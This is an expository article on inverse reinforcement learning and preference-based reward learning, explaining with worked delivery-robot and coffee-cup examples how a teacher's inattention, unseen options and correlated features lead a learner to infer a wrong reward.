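# How a teacher's blind spots make a learned reward function wrong, and how more diverse examples help

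## Learning a reward function from a teacher's examples

Reward learning is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from examples the person provides. The person, called the teacher, either carries out a task or judges which of two attempts at it was better. An algorithm, called the learner, then looks for a reward function that would explain those examples. A reward function is a rule that scores situations or behaviours, with high scores for those the teacher would approve of. A robot or program then plans or trains to get the highest score it can.

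When the examples are demonstrations, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Control theorists had worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s, and Ng and Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

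### Why infer a reward at all

An engineer could skip the inference in two ways, by writing the reward down or by having the machine copy the teacher's actions.

Writing a reward function by hand works for chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Most tasks are harder to score. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite two examples from Christiano and colleagues (2017), cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what number a machine should maximise. It is also easy to leave something out, and a system trained by reinforcement learning optimises only what the reward includes. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of a household robot that cleans the house but breaks things on the way.

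In copying, or behaviour cloning, the machine learns which action goes with which situation without working out what the teacher wants. That may be enough if the machine will only ever meet the situations the teacher met. But Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), point out that a cloned policy stays tied to the dynamics it was trained under, meaning how the world responded to actions, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics. This is because a machine that has the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes, as Ramachandran and Amir had already explained in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

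In a 2018 experiment described by Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged walker, known as the ant, and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but an ant given a reward learned in a form meant to be portable could develop a crawling gait. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is a 2024 Google Maps project, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

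People want a learned reward for situations in which nobody has shown the machine what to do, but the teacher's examples can't be used to check the reward there. An error in the reward can be harmless in the situations the examples cover and still do damage in others.

### States, features and weights

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot standing by the lift with a parcel. When the robot takes an action, the world moves to another state, and chance may affect which one. A trajectory, written τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state.

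A feature is a measurable aspect of all this. For a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a table, an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the features might include the tilt of the cup and its distance from a laptop. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for a list of reward weights of the same length. The simplest reward, and still a common one in theoretical work, is the weighted sum

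R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Summing the reward over the states visited in a trajectory τ gives R(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) contains the total of each feature over those states. The learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. Larger systems often replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but in the small version one can see every number.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this form to real routes. They collected satellite-positioning traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and described each trip by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They worked with costs (negative rewards) and expressed the learned costs in seconds. On trips held back from training, the route their model rated most likely shared about 79 per cent of its distance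 with the route the driver took. The figure was about 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the quickest route. The drivers' choices therefore seem to have reflected preferences beyond expected travel time, and the model learned some of those preferences without anyone writing them down.

A smaller case will serve as the running example from here on. A delivery robot watches a teacher choose routes through an office building. For every route the robot records two features: m, the minutes it takes, and c, the units of carpet it crosses. So φ(τ) = (m, c), and the learner assumes a cost of the form

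C(τ) = a·m + b·c, with R(τ) = −C(τ).

The teacher cares about minutes and not about carpet, so the true cost weights are a = 1 and b = 0. A ten-minute route has a cost of 10 whether it crosses three units of carpet or thirty. The learner isn't given these weights, nor is it told that longer routes in the teacher's building also have more carpet.

### Two models of how a teacher chooses

To get from choices to weights, the learner needs some assumption about how a person with given weights would choose. The obvious one is that the teacher always takes the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward. The usual assumption is softer. It makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

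P(τ | w, β) = exp(β·R(τ)) / Σ exp(β·R(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories τ′ the teacher could have taken, and makes the probabilities add up to one.

β measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow the reward. Suppose two routes differ only by two minutes, ignoring the carpet, and each minute lowers the reward by 1. With β = 1, the teacher is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to take the quicker route as the slower one, and so takes it 88 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, that falls to 55 per cent. At β = 0 both routes are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of taking the quicker route approaches 1. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a teacher has strong preferences and follows them unreliably or has mild preferences and follows them reliably. In practice, people fix either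 β or the scale of the weights.

The scatter in the teacher's choices can be interpreted in more than one way. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as the expert's imperfect ability to pick good actions. In the economists' version of the model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the chooser makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer can't see. The two interpretations give nearly the same formulas. The second matters here because it implies that if the teacher responds to something missing from the feature list, the model treats it as noise at best.

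Versions of the model also differ in whether they assign probabilities to whole paths, as Ziebart and colleagues do, or to one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir do, scoring each action by the best total reward that can follow it. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the path with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others, only because of where the paths fork. A learner that used the wrong model would mistake this effect of the street layout for a preference.

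The other standard kind of evidence is the comparison. The teacher sees two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(teacher prefers B to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(B)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference R(B) − R(A). It is one half when the two trajectories have equal reward, and 88 per cent when B's reward is higher by 2, as with the routes above.

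*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback all fit one exponential model, with a different set of options in the denominator for each. A demonstrator chooses among everything the robot could have done, while a person making a comparison chooses between the two trajectories shown. Comparisons are easier for the teacher, who needn't be able to do the task, but they can only cover trajectories that a person or program has already produced. In both cases, a feature with the same value in every option cancels out of the formula, so the choice gives no information about that feature's weight.

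### From choices to a posterior over weights

Bayes' rule runs the model backwards. The learner starts with a prior, P(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any examples. It multiplies this by the probability that a teacher with those weights would have made the observed choices:

P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) × P(choice 1 | w, β) × P(choice 2 | w, β) × …

Scaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior, a distribution over weights that measures how plausible each set is given the examples.

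In a simplified example without the carpet, the learner considers only two hypotheses, which it treats as equally likely: each minute reduces the reward by 1, or time has no effect on it. The teacher picks a ten-minute route over a twelve-minute one. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the learner's belief in the first rises from 50 to 64 per cent. It reaches 85 per cent after three such choices and exceeds 99 per cent after ten.

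If β is 0.1 instead, the same three choices raise the belief only to 57 per cent. β determines how strongly the learner treats each choice as evidence, so a learner that overestimates the teacher's reliability draws firm conclusions from choices that may have been careless. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues from theory and experiments that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and recommends inferring β from the data.

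The prior matters most where the examples give little information about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several priors: a flat one for when nothing is known about the reward beforehand, and others that favour rewards near zero in most states, because many real tasks have only a few states that matter. They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward. The machine can therefore plan with a single reward function, but a weight the examples barely constrain still goes into the plan as one definite number.

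Examples leave weights unconstrained, sometimes badly. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which Ng and Russell called a key issue. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since under it nothing the teacher does is a mistake. The exponential model rules out that case, because under it a teacher with no preferences would choose at random, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Villin and colleagues show that demonstrations in a given environment give no information about some combinations of weights, however many are collected there.

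Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes it. This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly but contains only the teacher's habits. A robot that planned with it in a refurbished building would keep making the old turns at the old corners. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of two features rules out this solution, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit for a choice between the two features.

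*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, yet produces a policy that performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. It does this by matching the expert's feature totals, and the result holds for the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. It offers much less assurance to someone who wants to use the learned reward in a different environment.

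The model of the teacher also differs from the real teacher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that every inverse reinforcement learning method needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward, and that this relationship is very complex in humans. Using a single β, for instance, means assuming that a person attends equally well to everything that matters. Merker and colleagues drop this assumption and give each feature its own β. Someone busy keeping the coffee upright may have a β near zero for the distance to the laptop. Then any weight on the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well, so the learner can't tell a teacher who doesn't care about the laptop from one who wasn't watching it.

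### Two neighbouring faults

The fault discussed here is that a learner infers the wrong reward function from a teacher's examples. Two better-known faults produce similar behaviour.

A hand-written reward can be wrong from the start. Pan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by building tasks in which an agent optimises a proxy reward that an engineer wrote. In the delivery case, a programmer might reward short trips and forget about wet floors. This error doesn't come from faulty inference, because the programmer wrote the reward directly.

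The other is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both described in 2022. Here the reward is correct and present throughout training, but the policy learns to pursue something that was only correlated with it. Suppose engineers reward the delivery robot only for saving minutes, and train it only in a building where the quick corridors happen to be the bare ones. The robot may learn to avoid carpet. The reward function would then correctly rank a quick carpeted corridor above a slow bare one, but the robot would still take the slow one.

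A wrongly inferred reward ranks behaviours incorrectly. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, which they define as a case where the learned reward predicts the teacher's preferences well on examples of the same kind that weren't used in training, but a policy that optimises it does badly by the true reward. Training the policy further can't fix this, because it only brings the robot's behaviour closer to what the wrong reward scores highly.

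## Why teachers give narrow examples

A blind spot is something that matters to the teacher but that the teacher doesn't notice, foresee or manage to show. Even careful people can have blind spots when they teach a robot, because they have limited attention, work in whatever room is available, and can only demonstrate what they think of and are physically able to do. This leaves a gap in the examples, and the learner usually can't tell from them where the gap is.

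### Too many aims at once

In the coffee-cup example from Merker and colleagues, the person guiding the robot arm concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. Keeping coffee away from the laptop matters too, but controlling the cup's angle, its clearance and its distance from every object at once is hard, so the arm passes close to the laptop in some demonstrations and well clear of it in others. When the robot later works alone, it keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

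Written out, their model with a separate β for each feature is:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

As before, we can infer only the product of β and the weight from the teacher's choices. This does little harm when all features share one β, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. But if each feature has its own β, we can't determine the relative sizes of the weights, which affect the ranking.

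Suppose two paths across the table differ only in their distance from the laptop, 10 centimetres for one and 40 for the other. A teacher who gives each extra 10 centimetres a weight of 1 and attends to the laptop with β = 1 takes the farther path 95 per cent of the time. A distracted teacher, with the same weight but a β of 0, takes each path half the time. So does an indifferent teacher, with a β of 1 but a weight of 0. Any set of demonstrations is equally probable from either of these two teachers, so a learner can't tell them apart, however many demonstrations it gets. Less extreme cases can also match. A teacher with a weight of 1 and a β of 0.1 takes the farther path 57 per cent of the time, and so does a teacher with a weight of 0.1 and a β of 1.

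A standard learner, which uses one β for everything, can become confident that a distracted teacher doesn't care about the laptop. Suppose it assumes β = 1, gives even odds to a laptop weight of 1 and a laptop weight of 0, and then sees four demonstrations, two close to the laptop and two wide of it. Its belief that the teacher doesn't care about the laptop rises to 97 per cent, and more demonstrations from the same distracted teacher will tend to push it higher. Merker and colleagues point out that current methods treat inconsistent behaviour as evidence of a low weight. A learner that allows for a β of 0 on the laptop can't tell distraction from indifference, but at least it doesn't become confident of the wrong answer.

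Some evidence suggests that real people trade attention between aims in this way. In Merker and colleagues' user study, 12 participants moved a real robot arm that held a mug. All had been told to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and people. In one condition, the robot named a feature it was uncertain about and asked for demonstrations that focused on it. When it named the distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop spread 3.4 times as widely as they did without guidance, and the mug's angle 1.9 times as widely. When it named the laptop, the spread was 2.0 times as wide for the distance from people and 2.1 times for the angle. Merker and colleagues attribute this to participants relaxing about whatever the robot hadn't mentioned.

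That may be right, but the spread also grew on the feature the robot did mention, by a factor of 4.5 in the task about people. Some participants took the request to mean keeping the arm at a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could. So people can vary widely on something they are attending to closely. The figures also describe differences between participants, whereas a learner usually has to interpret variation within one person's demonstrations. And because participants were told to concentrate on one thing, the study is weak evidence about what people attend to when nobody directs them.

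### Features the setting keeps constant

Even an attentive teacher can't show a preference about something that is the same in every option. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher works in a wing where every route between two offices crosses ten units of carpet. The carpet term then cancels out of every comparison, so the robot can't learn b from her choices.

Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant, features that rarely come up, and features that are difficult to exercise, such as the distance to an obstacle at the far edge of the workspace. Their model represents all of these as a β near 0, just as it represents inattention. That is reasonable for inference, since in each case the examples carry almost no information about the weight. But these causes can need different fixes. A distracted teacher can look again, but the teacher in the carpeted wing needs a different building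 to give more useful examples, however much attention she pays to the carpet.

Sometimes the feature does vary, but the teacher can't physically control it along with everything else. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a person correcting how a robot carries a bag past an obstacle, when the person can handle only one of the robot's arms at a time. The resulting trajectory has the right distance from the obstacle in some stretches and the right grip on the bag in others, but not both throughout. A learner that treats this trajectory as a demonstration of what the person wants is therefore learning from behavior the person didn't want.

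A gap of this kind can be harmless. In one of Merker and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrators ignored the arm's height above the table, and the reward learned from their demonstrations still performed well from the start. Paths that did well on the other three features apparently tended to do well on height too. This may not hold on another table.

### Situations the teacher doesn't foresee

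A teacher who hasn't thought of a situation gives no examples of it. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher demonstrates on weekday afternoons, and the cleaners mop the corridors at six. Every route she showed was dry, so wetness is another feature that never varied. Unlike with the carpeted wing, she can't warn anyone about this gap, because she never thought of wet floors. Designers who write rewards by hand make similar omissions, such as forgetting a type of terrain.

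The trouble is worse when the learner's feature list has the same omission. One evening the teacher stays late and takes a twelve-minute dry corridor instead of a ten-minute wet one. The robot records only minutes and carpet, so it has to attribute her choice to one of those or to noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem for robots that learn from physical corrections. They found that even methods that track their uncertainty fail, because these methods compare their hypotheses with each other without checking whether any of them is correct. Posterior probabilities always sum to one, so some set of weights will rank highest even if every set explains the teacher's choices badly.

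### Options the teacher can't see

In other cases the teacher is in the right situation but can't see all of it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

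The robot observes the choice but has to guess the choice set, meaning the options that go into the denominator of the exponential model, and a wrong guess changes what the choice appears to mean. The delivery robot can show by how much. There are three routes to the mail room:

| Route | Minutes | Units of carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 12 | 20 |
| Basement | 15 | 5 |
| Loading dock | 9 | 5 |

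The teacher wrongly believes that the loading-dock door is locked, so she compares only the atrium and the basement, and chooses the atrium. The learner considers two hypotheses and assigns them equal probability. Under the first, which is true, the teacher's cost is the number of minutes a route takes. Under the second, she also likes carpet, and each unit of it lowers the cost by half a point.

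If the learner knows that the teacher was choosing between two routes, it learns very little from her choice. With β = 1, the probability that she takes the atrium is 0.95 if she cares only about time and almost exactly 1 if she likes carpet, so the belief that she likes carpet rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. Suppose the learner instead assumes that she also considered the loading dock, which takes nine minutes. Someone who cares only about time would almost certainly have taken the dock, so the probability of the atrium drops to 0.05 if she cares only about time, but is still 0.99 if she likes carpet. Her single choice now raises the belief that she likes carpet to 95 per cent, and the robot will take the atrium, which is three minutes slower than the loading dock, to get carpet that the teacher doesn't care about.

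Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to find which mistakes about the choice set are most harmful. On four small grids with lava to avoid and a goal to reach, they drew one random choice set for a simulated person and another that the robot assumed the person had. The robot inferred a reward from the person's best available demonstration. The researchers then measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set. The loss can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the inferred reward closer to the true one.

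| Options the robot assumes | Does the person have the best option? | Mean loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some shared, some different | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some shared, some different | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happen when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, but the robot assumes a set of options that leaves out the worse ones and includes better ones the person didn't have. The person then seems to the robot to have picked the worst option available. In one example, the simulated person took a long route through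 lava because the only alternative had slightly more lava. The robot compared that route with shorter ones that had less lava, and inferred that the person wanted both lava and a long trip.

A theorem partly explains why the means are near zero. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and swapping the person's set with the robot's always gives an equally likely pair. Then the expected loss is exactly zero, because for every pair that produces a loss, the swapped pair produces an equal gain. This holds only on average, so a robot that makes the same mistake about the same teacher every day gets no benefit from the swapped cases.

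Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, since that makes the disastrous combination less likely. The loading-dock example shows how this advice can backfire, because the robot's mistake there was to credit the teacher with an option she didn't have. The robot makes the same kind of mistake in their own illustration of a realistic human bias. A simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end", and so never considers a route that avoids the lava altogether but ends elsewhere. The robot assumes the person rejected that route, and loses 0.666. These examples don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs with real teachers, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn choice sets aren't a realistic model of people.

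### Corrections that change more than the teacher meant

Some robots learn while they work. A person who dislikes what the arm is doing pushes it, and the robot treats the push as evidence about the reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, develop a method of this kind, partly from a 2018 paper by the same group called *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The robot works out the trajectory that the push seems to ask for, compares its features with those of the trajectory it had planned, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference:

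new w = old w + α·(φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory))

The number α sets the size of the step. If the person pushes the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table increases, and the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the task.

A robot arm has many joints, and people rarely manage to change one thing about its motion without changing others. Suppose the push raises closeness to the table by 0.4, which the person wants, and accidentally raises the tilt of the cup by 0.2. With α = 1, the robot adds 0.4 to the weight on closeness and 0.2 to the weight on tilt, so it learns to prefer a tilted cup even though the person only wanted the cup lower.

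To fix this, the group has the robot assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature, and update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on tilt stays the same. If the accidental change had been the larger one, the robot would have learned only from the accident.

The first comparison of the two rules was a simulation. The simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table and had no preference about its distance from their body, but tended to pull it towards themselves while correcting the height. A robot that updated every weight learned a preference about the cup's distance from the person's body, which the person then had to undo. On average, the person corrected that robot during 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically,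 so the difference came from the accidental part of the pushes.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the cup's angle were wrong. The one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. When the height and angle both needed fixing, it also ended up with weights closer to the true ones. When only the height needed fixing, it did better on the angle but worse on the height, and the overall difference between the robots wasn't significant. The angle result is the clearest sign of a misread correction, because nobody needed to change the angle in that task, yet the robot that learned from everything ended up further from the correct one. Unlike a person at home, the participants had seen the desired trajectory beforehand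 and knew how each robot would interpret their pushes.

A missing correction can also mislead a learner. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists assumptions that methods of this kind have relied on, including that people step in only when the robot's objective differs significantly from theirs, and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is needed. A person who is looking at the cup won't push the arm away from the laptop. If the robot treats the lack of a push as approval, it again counts the person's inattention as evidence for the wrong weight.

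### Doing a task and teaching it

Even a teacher who can see and control everything may choose examples that teach little, because doing a task well often doesn't show which features of it matter. In the delivery teacher's building, the longer routes also have more carpet. If she just does her job, she takes short routes with little carpet, so the robot can't tell from her choices whether she is avoiding delay, carpet or both. To show that carpet doesn't matter, she would have to take a quick route with a lot of it, but she has no reason to look for one unless she is thinking about what the robot might get wrong.

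People seem to change their behaviour when they know they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) compared people performing a task with people demonstrating it for someone else. In two experiments, the demonstrators acted differently, in ways that a model of deliberate teaching predicted, and standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learned more from them. So a log of someone's ordinary work is probably a worse source of examples than a lesson from the same person.

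Telling teachers what makes an example useful can also improve their lessons. Cakmak and Lopes, in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), built an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations for navigation tasks. They used it to write instructions for human teachers, and a user study supported the value of the instructions. Such instructions help only with gaps that someone can anticipate well enough to write about. Losey and colleagues prefer to adapt the learner to the way everyday users teach rather than instruct the teacher. But their learner starts from a list of features that someone else has supplied, and interpreting the teacher's pushes better won't reveal a feature missing from that list.

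### Showing only good behaviour

Teachers mostly demonstrate successful behaviour. In the exponential model, the learner can still learn about bad behaviour, because it compares each demonstration with everything else the teacher could have done, including the bad options the teacher passed up. Many of the reward models that robotics researchers now use don't make this comparison. They take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and return a score for each frame.

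Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models give scores that are too high because the people who build them have too few recordings of failure. Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce on real hardware, and researchers usually filter out the ones that do happen because robots that learn by imitation need good examples. In successful recordings, progress on the task and acceptable behavior nearly always occur together, so a model can perform well on them by measuring only progress.

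The test covered three models. ReWind learns to predict how far through a successful video each frame comes, and its examples of failure are altered versions of successful videos. Dopamine is a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) trained further on labels of task progress. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to reason about the video and score it. The test used RoboArena, a benchmark in which people watch several robot policies attempt the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The measure was the fraction of pairs of attempts that a model put in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would give 0.5.

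On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. Agreement fell as the tasks became more delicate, and was 52 to 62 per cent for tool use. In a video filmed for the study, a robot instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores. When another robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was meant to pour them onto, the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising during the spill.

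These results show that the models overlook failures that people care about, but they don't show that a shortage of failure data is the reason. Small errors in delicate tasks are harder to see, so agreement might well fall as tasks get harder, whatever the training data contained. Tian and colleagues address a related objection, that the models lack information about force, touch and sound, by noting that people can judge these attempts accurately without it. This establishes that the video contains the evidence, but leaves open whether the models miss it because they had too few failures to learn from or because they are poor at following fine physical detail.

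Their second experiment is closer to a test of the claim. They gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, with no retraining, and measured its agreement with people again. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures to the descriptions improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest tasks, such as pouring and tool use. For those they also had to add a score for every moment of the failed attempt, which improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. The weak effect of text alone supports their claim, since it suggests that a general model's knowledge of what can go wrong doesn't easily carry over to recognising it on video.

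The gain may not be due entirely to showing the model bad behaviour. The experiment used only GVL, because it accepts new examples without retraining, and GVL wasn't trained on successful robot demonstrations. The experiment compared failure examples with no examples, and an equal number of labelled successes might also have helped. The moment-by-moment scores also carried information about human judgement. They came from sampling ten sets of scores from GVL for a pair of attempts, keeping one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and using its scores for the attempt the evaluator liked less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model how people judge, in which case well-chosen successes with the same kind of labels could produce part of the gain.

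The argument's logic is stronger than its evidence so far. Some critics would rather have reward models estimate their own uncertainty than have people collect failures. Tian and colleagues reply that this is extremely hard to do with successes alone. A false positive is a bad attempt that gets a good score, so nobody can measure how often that happens from data without bad attempts. The comparison formula supports them, because if no attempt in the data ever hits the bowl, both attempts in every pair have the same value for collisions, and the weight on collisions cancels out as the carpet did. Altered copies of successful videos provide some contrast, but Tian and colleagues doubt that they resemble the failures a robot produces when its own mistakes compound. They ask laboratories and companies to begin by keeping and releasing the failures that already occur in routine operation and debugging,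 which wouldn't require anyone to stage an accident.

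## How correlated features produce a spurious preference

The delivery robot's teacher wants short trips and doesn't care about carpet, but in her building longer routes also have more carpet. A robot that learns from her choices may take a longer route to avoid carpet. That would be a spurious preference, one the learner infers because a feature is correlated with something the teacher cares about. It can arise even if the teacher is attentive, the learner has the right features and its model of her choices is correct, and watching her for longer in the same building doesn't remove it.

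### The carpet calculation

Suppose that on each trip the teacher chooses between two routes, and that one of them always takes 2 minutes longer and crosses 2 more units of carpet. The learner's cost is a·m + b·c, so the longer route costs 2a + 2b more. With β = 1, the exponential model gives

P(teacher takes the shorter route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(a + b)))

This probability depends only on the sum of the two weights. The true weights, a = 1 and b = 0, make it 0.88, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, a = 0 and b = 1, and even a = 2 and b = −1, which would describe a teacher who strongly dislikes delay and likes carpet.

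As the teacher makes more choices, the share of trips on which she takes the shorter route settles at 88 per cent, and only a + b = 1 matches that share. Her occasional slips make it possible to determine the sum. If she took the shorter route every time, a larger sum would always fit a little better, so her choices would not fix its size.

The learner has only its prior for dividing the sum into separate weights. A common prior gives each weight a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prior treats the two features alike, so the learner's best estimate splits the sum evenly, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

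The robot then moves to a new building, where it has to choose between a carpeted corridor and a bare one:

| Route | Minutes | Units of carpet | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpeted corridor | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bare corridor | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |

It takes the bare corridor and loses 2 minutes on every trip. In the old building, the same weights predict the teacher's choices exactly as well as the true weights do.

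More trips in the old building won't help, and we can see why by replacing a and b with their sum and their difference. Under the normal prior these two quantities are independent, and each starts with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The probability of the teacher's choices contains the sum but not the difference, so Bayes' rule narrows the distribution of the sum and leaves the distribution of the difference as it was. In round figures:

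| Choices observed | Standard deviation of a + b | Standard deviation of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1.4 |

In the new building, the comparison between the corridors depends mostly on the difference, a − b. The learned cost of the carpeted corridor minus that of the bare one is −2a + 3b, which equals 0.5(a + b) − 2.5(a − b). The learner has measured a + b to two decimal places, but it has no information about a − b, which has five times the weight.

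The posterior itself is reasonable enough. Once the sum is fixed at 1, the carpet weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so the true value of zero is less than one standard deviation from the mean. The bare corridor is better if b is above 0.4, which has a probability of only 56 per cent under the posterior. A robot that plans with the posterior mean alone ignores this uncertainty.

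### The role of the prior

Since the even split comes from the prior, a different prior can produce a different robot from the same choices. It doesn't take much of a change. Suppose an engineer records carpet in half-units, so that the longer route has 4 more of them instead of 2, and keeps the same normal prior on each weight. A given carpet weight now explains more of the teacher's behaviour, and the best estimate shifts towards carpet. If the engineer counts in double units, it shifts towards time. Here are the results with unlimited data, converted back to whole units, along with two cases in which the learner allows only one feature to matter:

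| Assumption | Cost per minute | Cost per unit of carpet | Carpeted corridor | Bare corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, whole units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Normal prior, half-units | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Normal prior, double units | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Only time matters | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Only carpet matters | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All five fit the old building perfectly. In the new one, two send the robot down the quick corridor and three down the slow one.

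A sparse prior, which prefers rewards with few non-zero weights, would favour the last two rows. The true reward is sparse, but "only time" and "only carpet" are equally sparse, so this prior rules out the even split without giving any reason to choose the correct extreme. If the learner averages over the two, it gets 0.5 and 0.5 again.

The usual mathematical version, a Laplacian prior, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |a| + |b|. With whole units, that sum is 1 for every split between the two extremes, so the prior favours none of them. With half-units, it puts all the weight on carpet, and with double units, all of it on time. Some learners have this prior even though nobody chose it. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's original method, which selects the reward that most clearly separates the teacher's behaviour from the alternatives, is equivalent to finding the most probable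 reward under a Laplacian prior.

Even when a learner has no stated prior, its final weights can depend on its starting weights. A standard training method adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between that feature's total in the teacher's choices and the total the current weights predict. In the old building, the gap for minutes always equals the gap for carpet, so every adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, and no amount of training removes an initial difference between them. If both cost weights start at zero, they finish at 0.5, but if they start at a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, they finish at 0.8 and 0.2, and the robot takes the quick corridor.

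Neural networks start from random weights too, and their structure and training method make some functions easier to reach than others, a tendency called inductive bias. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the new environment has very different states from the old one, the learned reward there will mostly depend on this bias. A network's bias may be harder to write down than a normal prior, but in the carpet case it also determines which reward is learned among those that fit the teacher's choices equally well.

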